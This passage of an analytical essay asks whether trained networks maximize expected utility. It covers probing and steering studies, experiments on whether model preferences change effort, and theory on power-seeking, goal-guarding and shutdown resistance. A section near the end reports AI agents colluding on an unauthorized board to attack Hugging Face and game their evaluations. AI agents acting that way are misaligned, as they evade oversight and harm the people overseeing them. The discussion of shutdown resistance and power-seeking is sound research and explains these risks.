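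### A chess network that looks ahead

Training can produce at least part of what a network would need to maximize expected utility. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela, an open-source chess program, without the search program that normally accompanies it. They used tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves.

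Their main method was *activation patching*. Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute for a particular input. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a corrupted version of that puzzle. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the corrupted run into the original run, and measured how much this reduced the probability the network assigned to the correct move.

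In these puzzles, the first move is the network's own, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's follow-up. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the first move's landing square or the corrupted square also had large effects. Even the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle mattered much less. The researchers also identified components that pass information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's.

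So the network uses information about a later move when it chooses the present one. This is good evidence of look-ahead, but a maximizer must also compare the results of different moves, and the experiment doesn't show that the network scores those results. It might recognize a winning combination as a familiar pattern, without comparing it with alternatives.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the network encodes information about the opponent's moves, but that patching gives no conclusive evidence that this information affects its choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there or works but is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. An engineer who found only the look-ahead mechanism would therefore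 sometimes predict the wrong move.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The agent was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no model of how the game responds to its moves.

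The researchers first looked for concepts useful in planning, using probes, which are small programs that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. They then traced how plans formed inside the agent. Finally, they altered those plans and confirmed that this affected what the agent did. The agent began to form plans at the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra computing time. Its method strongly resembled bidirectional search, which works forward from the present position and backward from the goal until the two paths meet.

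This is stronger evidence of goal-directed machinery than a record of the agent's moves could provide. But planning requires a goal, not necessarily a utility function. A bidirectional search can work from one desired arrangement of the boxes, without assigning numbers to the others. Utilities matter when an agent has to weigh outcomes against each other, such as when it can take a small certain reward or risk it for a larger one. Researchers could build levels that offer this choice, then look for a quantity in the network that tracks how the agent values the two rewards.

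### Reading utilities from a language model

Mazeika and colleagues did look for utilities directly. Mazeika and colleagues used three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and trained *linear probes* on their activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results:

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = w \cdot h(x) + c$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations when the model processes a description of outcome $x$, $\hat{\mu}(x)$ is the predicted mean utility, and the researchers adjusted $w$ and $c$ to fit the model's recorded choices. They predicted the variance of each utility the same way. The probe's accuracy was near chance for smaller models, but as the models got larger it approached the accuracy of utilities fitted to the choices without using the activations. Mazeika and colleagues call this direct evidence that the models represent utilities.

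But the weighted sum comes from the researchers' probe, and the network may never compute it. To understand a sentence about an outcome, a model has to represent details such as whether somebody dies, how much money changes hands and how many people are affected. A probe can learn to subtract for deaths and add for money, producing a total that plays no role in the model. Larger models understand the descriptions better, so the probe would improve with model size even if no model had utilities. A linear probe also gives each outcome a single number, so its output will look like a utility function whatever the network does.

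*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about knowledge. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. The paper adds that even a state that represents the world need not be a belief, since people also imagine things. Similarly, a network could represent how much people would enjoy a kayak without that representation affecting what it chooses.

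Networks carry some information about people's preferences. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained probes to predict from a small language model's activations which of two replies people had preferred. In the first version of the paper, a linear probe picked the preferred reply 84.5 percent of the time. With better controls, the figure fell to about 61 percent. The drop is a reason for caution about probe accuracies in general, though it doesn't show that the figures from Mazeika and colleagues are too high. The study also shows that a successful probe for "preference" may be reading information about other people's preferences rather than the network's own.

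### Changing a preference from inside

To show that a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity and see whether the network's behavior changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which a model chose between two tasks. The researchers had identified a "preference vector", a direction in the model's activations. They added it to the activations for the words describing one task and subtracted it from those for the other, and this controlled which task the model chose. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The preference vector worked about equally well when one task was harmful and the other benign, so its effect isn't limited to choices between equally acceptable options.

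The intervention had its greatest effect at layer 23, but probes generalized best at layer 32, so the layer where a preference is easiest to read is not the one where changing it has the most effect. Mazeika and colleagues reported accuracy at the best layer for reading, but that accuracy does not reliably show where, or whether, the model uses the information.

This is the best evidence so far that something in a language model works somewhat like a utility. But when both tasks were benign and the researchers changed only one of them, subtracting enough of the vector controlled the choice perfectly, while adding it gave the task only a small boost. This fits poorly with a simple comparison of two utilities, where raising one should usually matter about as much as lowering it. The vector may partly work as a signal to avoid a task, or a large subtraction may disrupt the model's reading of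 the description. The experiment also covers only choices between pairs of tasks, so it doesn't show whether the same quantity guides anything else the model does.

### Offering models what they prefer

If a model's fitted utilities guide its behaviour in general, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

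They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and enacting political policies. They then fitted a Thurstonian model to some of the choices. It correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the rest on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model in every area. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, says that the rankings were mostly sensible, with elephants above cockroaches, but that they also placed people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe.

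Next, the researchers asked the models to write persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. They presented each task as a competition and told the model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three language models judged each of the 8,400 pairs of texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes.

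The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, leaving out ties. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so the result is compatible with no effect at all. To check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice, the researchers ran three other comparisons in the same way:

| What differed between the two prompts | Text that the percentage refers to | Share of wins |
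|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort, or none | With the request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | Harmful | 40.5% |

The request for effort made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of them. The request also measurably changed the texts. For example, it made incident reports about 66 words longer, compared with less than two words for the preferred outcome.

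Each of the 28 combinations has at most 300 comparisons, and the researchers corrected for testing so many combinations, so an effect of several percentage points could go undetected in any one of them. The average over all 28 could miss only a much smaller effect. Larger differences in utility didn't improve performance either, and the models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than with nothing at stake. On the essay task, letting the models reason first made no difference.

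Asking the models for effort improved their texts, so they had not been doing their best before, even for the outcomes they ranked highest. This contradicts one possible defense of the utility function, which is that an agent for which effort has no downside would do its best for any good outcome, and so would write equally good texts to save pandas or people.

### Objections to the experiment

A commenter on the post suggested that the models could tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful causes did change the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The second point is stronger, because developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and a sentence about bioweapons might trigger that training whether or not the model believes the sponsor exists.

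The prompt may also have discouraged the effect. The post's example tells the model to focus solely on the essay topic and not to mention the sponsor, which a model that follows instructions closely might take as an instruction to ignore the outcome. The researchers also didn't test people for comparison. A professional translator might do equally good work for a charity she loves and one she finds dull, and this wouldn't show that she had no preferences.

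The one exception was at the largest differences in utility, where the preferred outcome did win reliably more often. According to the post, this came entirely from the political policies. The apparent cause was worse writing for policies the models ranked low, since highly ranked policies did no better than having no outcome. This resembles the effect of harmful causes. Perhaps a strongly disfavoured outcome can make a model do worse even though a favoured one doesn't make it do better, but one group of results is weak evidence for this.

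### Advice, refusals and reading questions

Preferences were clearer in a UK AI Security Institute study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested five unnamed leading models on 72 entities that could receive donations. The models' rankings were stable, and those from pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those the models gave directly, where 1 means identical order.

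The researchers then tested whether the models would act on their preferences without being told to. When asked in separate conversations which of two entities a user should donate to, the models gave advice that matched their preferences almost perfectly, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When they divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 entities, the amounts correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

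The near-perfect match for advice is unsurprising, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. The refusals are more informative, since refusing is a different kind of act from ranking. But a model might rank a controversial organization low and separately refuse because it was trained to stay neutral, in which case the ranking wouldn't cause the refusal. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and don't establish causes.

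They also attached donations to tasks, much as Zhou and Ackerman did. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and correct answers would supposedly help a user win money for a particular entity. Two models did better for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, while one did slightly worse and two showed no reliable difference. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, but they had too few trials to detect a small one.

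### Is writing quality the wrong place to look?

Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may hide preferences during tasks. Developers reward models for doing good work regardless of its purpose. Hospitals similarly expect doctors to treat patients they dislike as carefully as anyone else, but a doctor's preferences still show when she chooses her friends. On this view, Zhou and Ackerman should have looked at what models choose rather than how well they work, because training has removed the influence of preferences on how well they work.

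This is a good reply to the claim that the models have no preferences, and the donation advice supports it. It gives weaker support to the claim that they maximize expected utility. A maximizer weighs everything it cares about on one scale, including the quality of its work and the number of lives saved. If a model ranks saving 1,000 people near the top but won't write a more careful essay to save them, either it doesn't believe the offer or its ranking of outcomes is not on the same scale as whatever governs its writing.

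The evidence from choices is also mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted models' preferences to their answers to questions, then used those preferences to predict what the models would do in games that involve money, a partner and the environment. The comparison covered only the final round of each game, when a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. How wrong they were about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model. So a utility function fitted to answers may not predict even other choices, which are the evidence the reply depends on.

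Zhou and Ackerman go further and conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences found by these methods are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable if the worry is that a model will work to satisfy those preferences, but a biased ranking can do harm even if the model makes no effort to act on it. If a model advises thousands of donors, or helps an official decide which patients to fund, its ranking affects people through the answers it gives.

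A more decisive experiment would combine these methods. Researchers could find the preference vector for an outcome such as saving pandas, increase it, and see whether the model then recommends panda charities more often and also accepts worse terms in a game to help pandas. If increasing the vector changed both kinds of choice, and changed them less when the pandas' rescue was less probable, a realist would have good reason to call the vector a utility. If it changed only the answers to A-or-B questions, the vector would be part of how the model answers such questions, and researchers would have to look elsewhere for a utility function.

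## Which conclusions about AI hold even if no network has a utility function?

Carnot derived his limit on the efficiency of heat engines from the caloric theory of heat. The limit survived when that theory was rejected, because Clausius derived it from a true premise. We can similarly test the predictions that advanced AI will seek power, guard its goals, pursue them without limit and resist being switched off, by asking whether they also follow from a premise that is weaker than expected utility maximization and might be true of a neural network.

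### Why a maximizer would want power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes. He supposes we know only that an agent maximizes expected utility, that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among them.

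Suppose such an agent can choose between a travel voucher for Bangkok only and one good for either Bangkok or Cardiff. If it prefers Cardiff, it takes the second voucher. If it prefers Bangkok, the vouchers are equally good and it tosses a coin. We don't know which city it prefers, so if we treat the two preferences as equally likely, the chance that it takes the second voucher is 3/4.

The result is stronger when extra power helps with every goal. Suppose an agent with little money can raise the chance of any one of three outcomes to 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. With more money, it can raise the chance to 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. If the outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the agent can get an expected utility of 0.625 with little money and 0.85 with more. It would accept up to a 26 percent risk of the worst outcome to get the extra money. Every maximizer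 that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes prefers more money in this example.

Tarsney applies these results to survival, information and resources. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same result by doing nothing, so survival removes almost no options. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it.

He assumes that the agent is a maximizer, though he doubts the coherence arguments for expecting one. But the result about money needs only the independence axiom and a single preference, not complete preferences or a utility function. Suppose an agent can't compare most outcomes but prefers the first to the third. Whatever plan it would follow with little money, more money lets it follow almost the same plan, with a little probability moved from the third outcome to the first. By independence, it prefers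 the altered plan. So if the money is free, the agent will take it, provided that it never follows a plan when it prefers another available one.

### Two doors

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), the alignment researcher Alex Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. They measure an agent's power in a given situation by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

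Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose between B and C. If each outcome's utility is a random number between 0 and 1, the left door gives an average utility of 1/2, and the right door gives 2/3 because the agent can take the better of two outcomes. A comes first in only two of the six strict rankings of A, B and C, so the agent prefers the right door under the other four.

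Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards to states make it best to avoid the nearest ghost, because a dead player can't reach any other state. Like Tarsney's results, these theorems assume an agent that makes the best possible choices.

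### Rules that can be redirected

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that assumption. In the two-door example, we can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to A, B and C in six ways. The table shows how many of the six make each door more likely under various decision rules.

| How the agent picks an outcome | Left door | Right door | Equally likely |
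|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Takes the worst | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Usually takes the best, with occasional lapses | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks at random from those worth at least 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Picks at random from all three | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always takes A | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule favours the left door overall, because no change to the utilities makes it choose the right door.

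Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings make it favour the first set, rearranging the settings makes it favour the second. The settings needn't be utilities. They could be the positions of a dial that sends the agent left at position 1 and right at positions 2 to 6. If every setting that favours the left door can be rearranged into $n$ different settings that favour the right door, and no two left-door settings share any of these, then

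$$N_{\text{right}} \geq n\,N_{\text{left}}$$

where $N_{\text{right}}$ and $N_{\text{left}}$ count the settings that favour each door. The proof is a matter of counting. For the agent that takes the best outcome, $n$ is 2, since we can swap the utility of A with that of either B or C.

An agent can tend toward the larger set of outcomes without maximizing anything, as long as somebody could redirect it toward other goals. Keeping the conclusion without the assumption of maximization resembles what Clausius did for Carnot, when he kept Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines but dropped the assumption that heat is conserved.

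However, the theorem predicts survival only for rules that can be redirected between outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a situation in the video game Montezuma's Revenge where the player dies unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible actions. If a rule chooses between actions, most of its settings make the player take one of the other four and die. If it chooses between later outcomes, most settings make the player climb down, because a living player can reach more outcomes.

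A neural network's training can have this property. In the same game, training that rewards keys more than swords might produce an agent that stays in the first room, while swapping the two rewards might produce one that leaves to look for a sword. This works only if the training method can discover the sword. An older method called DQN never produces an agent that leaves the first room, whatever the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to redirect, and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. Their theorem applies to the training process, so it holds even if the trained network has no utility function.

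### How weak the tendency is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts expected utility maximization for the sake of argument and asks what follows if an agent's desires are random. He assumes that no possible world is likely to satisfy the agent better than another, that the agent's satisfaction with a world is as likely to be above average by a given amount as below average by that amount, and that how much the agent likes one world is no evidence of how much it likes the others.

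For any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. This is compatible with the two doors, because a random agent is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, and likewise for A and C, but has only a one in three chance of preferring A to both. Gallow accepts that agents tend to favour acts that leave them more choices later. He also finds that they tend to leave less to chance and, in many decisions, to preserve their desires.

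But having more choices later is different from surviving. Suppose an agent can end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again after each round it survives, up to nine rounds. It can plan to stop after any number of rounds from zero to nine. If it is equally likely to follow each of these ten plans, it has a 90 percent chance of pulling the trigger at least once. Ending the game safely keeps it alive but gives it no further choices.

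Gallow also points out that an act can be more likely than each alternative without being likely. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either. Something can also be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* draws the same distinction between values that would help an agent achieve its goal and values that it is likely to pursue.

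These objections limit the theorems, but Gallow's own assumptions are also open to question. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi will probably be about equally satisfied with two worlds that contain the same digits. Ordinary goals group worlds in this way, and many of these goals are easier to achieve with more resources. Gallow's probability distribution leaves out these groups because it treats satisfaction in each world as independent. In an online discussion, Gallow said that critics should object to this distribution, and asked which one they would use instead.

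Tarsney shows that we can't say which of two options gives an agent more useful power without knowing something about its goals. Suppose an agent faces four outcomes. It can either eliminate one and get each of the other three with probability 1/3, or raise the probability of one to 1/2 and get each of the others with probability 1/6. Let outcomes the agent is content with have utility 1 and the rest 0. An agent that is content with every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 by eliminating that outcome, and 5/6 by taking the second option. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 by eliminating one of the others, and 1/2 by raising the probability of the one it wants.

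Tarsney thinks the prediction is better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. Few maximizers would turn that down unless the downsides were large or they could already expect to do very well. In a world where many agents compete and pursuing power is risky, he thinks we may learn little from the argument.

Developers choose rewards for particular purposes, not at random, so counting all possible rewards is a poor way to estimate what their networks will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for power-seeking needs more substantive assumptions about AI agents, possibly including technical ones about how they are built. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), developers who penalize power-seeking when they notice it may still reward agents that seek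 power discreetly, because power often leads to results that the developers reward.

### Guarding a goal

Omohundro's chess robot protects its utility function because a robot with different goals would play less chess. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't imply that an agent will do this, since they apply to its preferences at one moment and don't require those preferences to last. The argument also needs the premise that the agent judges its future actions by its present preferences.

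Given that premise, Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to keep them than to change them. Suppose the agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it choose the first prize. It may also care whether its desires change, so there are three results to compare. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two results, and changing them gives it the third, as with the two doors. If all three are equally likely to be the best, the chance that it keeps its desires is 2/3.

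If we drop completeness, the agent has fewer preferences to protect from change. For example, the agent with a gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album prefers neither to the other. If engineers plan to retrain it tonight to prefer the album, it has no reason to stop them. It would have a reason if the retraining were going to make it prefer the egg minus a dollar to the egg.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal of its own. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but it does less to undermine the prediction that agents will preserve their goals. An agent that wants to play chess next year may learn that engineers will remove that desire tomorrow. It can still foresee that it will play less chess as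 a result. Whether it acts on this depends on whether its present aim extends to next year.

### Pushing without limit

Suppose Bostrom's agent is 99 percent sure that it has made 32 paperclips, and each check removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.009 to the probability, the second adds 0.0009, and so on. If nothing else matters to the agent, it never stops. But if each check lowers its utility by 0.001, where success counts as 1, a maximizer makes one check and stops. So the conclusion that the agent never stops requires both maximization and a utility function that gives no weight to the drawbacks of checking.

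The continuity axiom doesn't cause the endless checking, and dropping it can make the checking worse. An agent that puts a correct count above any saving of wire violates continuity, and it will give up any amount of wire to raise the probability that its count is correct by another 0.0009. Dropping completeness can instead allow the agent to stop. If it neither prefers one of a slightly surer count and a little spare wire nor is indifferent between them, it can stop checking at any point without going against its preferences.

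Some decision rules are designed to be less extreme than maximizing. A *satisficer* picks at random from the plans that are good enough. A *quantilizer* picks at random from a top fraction of the plans, such as the best tenth. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans for making paperclips, and the one with the highest expected utility is to seize a wire factory. A maximizer always picks that plan. If 600 plans are good enough, a satisficer has a 1 in 600 chance of picking it, and a quantilizer that uses the top tenth has a 1 in 100 chance.

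But Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers both rules, and agents that follow either one still tend toward the larger set of outcomes. If most of the 600 good enough plans involve acquiring extra wire, the satisficer will probably acquire it. So an agent with a limited target can still gather more than it needs, though it has no reason to keep gathering.

The evidence from networks also counts against a general drive to pursue goals without limit. The language models Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote no better when working toward the outcomes they ranked highest, and training on pass-or-fail tests doesn't reward extra work on a program that already passes. A network might still work very hard at a particular task, but only because of what it was trained or instructed to pursue.

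### Resisting shutdown

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) considers an agent with a button that shuts it down. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody presses the button if the agent leaves it alone, a 10 percent chance if the agent tries to prevent the pressing, and a 90 percent chance if the agent tries to cause it. An agent that prefers to keep running would rather have a 90 percent chance of doing so than a 50 percent chance, so it tries to prevent the pressing. An agent that prefers to be shut down tries to cause it.

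In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proved theorems about agents that can be represented as expected utility maximizers. Thornley's later theorems cover a wider class, so an agent doesn't need a utility function to resist shutdown. They assume, among other conditions, that the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available, and that the agent predicts its own later choices. Language models can violate the first condition, as Buchanan and Foster found when they offered an extra portfolio. But violating it doesn't make a model safe, because an agent can choose erratically and still disable its shutdown button.

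Thornley also proves, roughly, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one position of the button. A cleaning robot illustrates the role of completeness. If the robot stays on, it might clean five, six or seven rooms, and it prefers to clean more. If its preferences are complete, it can count shutdown as exactly equal to at most one of these outcomes. If that outcome is cleaning six rooms, the robot will resist shutdown when it expects to clean seven and seek shutdown when it expects to clean five. If its preferences are incomplete, with a gap between shutdown and all three outcomes, it has no preference about the button in any of these cases.

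Patience increases the danger. According to Thornley, agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to control the button later, and more patient agents will make larger ones. Suppose a robot could gain 100 more days of work by giving up some of its output today. Those 100 days are worth about one day's work today if the robot values each day's work half as much as the previous day's, and about 63 days' work if it values each day's work at 99 percent of the previous day's.

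Even an expected utility maximizer need not resist shutdown, because a utility function over complete histories can assign a high value to leaving the shutdown button alone. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might similarly dislike seeking power even when power would be useful. The prediction that a maximizer will resist shutdown therefore always assumed that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about how it treats the button.

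In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to build agents with the right kind of gap in their preferences. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent can prefer cleaning seven rooms to cleaning six in the same time, but has no preference between a long working life and a short one. The agents moved around a small grid and could press buttons to make the game last longer. Training rewarded them for doing well at whatever length the game turned out to be, and for choosing each available length equally often. They came close to the best possible score on both measures.

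This shows that training can produce useful agents that don't favour longer games, at least in a very simple world. But the agents choose at random between lengths, so they still sometimes press the buttons. The hope is that an agent with no preference about length also won't give anything up to control it. This result doesn't show whether that holds for language models, which have learned from text by people who mostly want to stay alive.

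### Which predictions are left

The predictions can be sorted by what they need in place of a utility function.

| Prediction | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes free means to its ends | A preference between outcomes, and a preference for better chances | Survives |
| It seeks power at a cost, or at people's expense | Goals, costs and chances of success that make this worthwhile | Weakens |
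| It guards its goals | Present aims that extend into the future, and a change that would harm them | Weakens |
| It resists shutdown | A preference for staying on, and no stronger reason to leave the button alone | Weakens |
| It pushes without limit | An aim that further effort always serves, and nothing else that matters as much | Falls as a general prediction |

The predictions marked "weakens" may hold for some networks and not others, so researchers have to find out what a particular network prefers and how long those preferences last. The last prediction may also hold for an unusual network, but neither the coherence arguments nor ordinary training gives reason to expect such networks to be typical.

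### Aims that last as long as a task

None of these premises requires an agent to keep the same aim throughout its existence. For example, OpenAI agents coordinated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face over several days on an unauthorized message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the AI evaluation organization METR. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that was scoring their work.

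The aim of passing the evaluation is enough to explain this. Agents with that aim have a reason to seek information, access and help from other agents, because all three make success more likely. They don't need to rank outcomes beyond the evaluation. A lasting utility function could also explain the attack. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give the same agents unrelated tasks and see whether they still went after scoring programs when doing so didn't help with those tasks.

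If the aim ends with the task, the agents have no reason to protect it or to stay running afterwards. That would make long-term plots less likely, but it would give little protection during the task. An agent that works for several days has time to do serious damage, and if it leaves instructions that other agents adopt, the aim can outlast the first agent.

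## Can the concept be refined into one that fits trained networks?

Several predictions about AI assume only that a network has some aim, which may last no longer than a task. Researchers have therefore proposed concepts with weaker requirements than "expected utility maximizer". A proposal corrects the old concept if it drops a particular assumption, comes in measurable degrees, and reduces to maximization when the assumption holds. The virial terms with $B$ and $C$ correct the ideal gas law in this way. A proposal that doesn't meet these conditions may still be useful, but it describes a different property.

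### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that an agent always takes the best option. It builds on Dennett's intentional stance with a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which is how useful it is for an observer to ascribe a particular goal to a system.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid with cheese to its left or right, and goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. An observer who guesses gives each direction a probability of 1/2. A second observer, who assumes the mouse wants cheese and is fairly good at getting it, gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8. MEG takes the average logarithm of the probabilities the second observer gave to the mouse's actual moves and subtracts the same average for the guesser. The second observer's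 average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 and the guesser's is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

For a system that makes a series of choices, each among $n$ actions, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

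Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, $a_t$ is its action in situation $s_t$, and $\pi_\beta$ is a policy that pursues the utility function $U$ with competence $\beta$. For a single decision, $\pi_\beta$ gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \bar{U}(a)}$, where $\bar{U}(a)$ is the action's expected utility. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the policy approaches an expected utility maximizer. $\pi_\beta$ is the most random of all the policies that achieve the same expected utility, so modeling the system this way assumes nothing about it beyond its goal and its level of success.

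MEG therefore has the form of a correction. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues describe a version of the measure that would give it a negative score.

The score depends heavily on which utility functions the researcher considers. Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese, or that it wants to avoid cheese, predicts its moves no better than guessing, and its score for any utility function over cheese is 0. If utility may depend on direction, a function that assigns higher utility to going left predicts every move, and the mouse scores 0.69. Any policy without randomness gets the top score when its own actions count as outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes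 would tell us little.

They also tested the measure in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When they used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it appeared to be aiming for only those. The best-fitting goal can therefore be narrower than the one the designers rewarded, and this difference can't be detected from the score alone.

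In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to hunger, and whether it would still want cheese that it could eat only later. In their view, a score shows only how well a particular formal model fits the system. They also object that MEG treats the mouse as the only agent. If two mice race for the same cheese and watch each other, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

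The questions about cheese seem less damaging than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. A researcher can separate many of these goals by changing the circumstances, for instance by swapping one piece of cheese for another. Once she has stated the goal and the circumstances, anyone can repeat her measurement. The objection about other agents is more serious for language models, since hundreds of them worked together in the attack on Hugging Face.

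### Agents and devices

Assuming that a system has a goal may predict its behavior better than guessing but worse than a simple rule. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with rules. It describes agents by the functions they optimize and devices by how they respond to each input. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can play well by reacting directly to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's weights.

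If an observer thinks beforehand that agents and devices are equally likely, then after watching the system

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over possible devices. Their test system moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons, each a possible goal.

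Suppose the system is already moving up through empty cells and takes ten more steps straight toward the red balloon, each of which is the single best move. An agent that wants the red balloon, with an error rate that could be anything from 0 to 1, would do this with probability 1/11. The other three goals fit so badly that they add almost nothing, so $M_g$ is about a quarter of 1/11, or 0.023. The basic form of the equations for devices gives 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or about 0.0035. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore 0.87. If the observer had considered 100 possible goals, and none of the others fitted the path, the same ten steps would give a probability of only 0.21.

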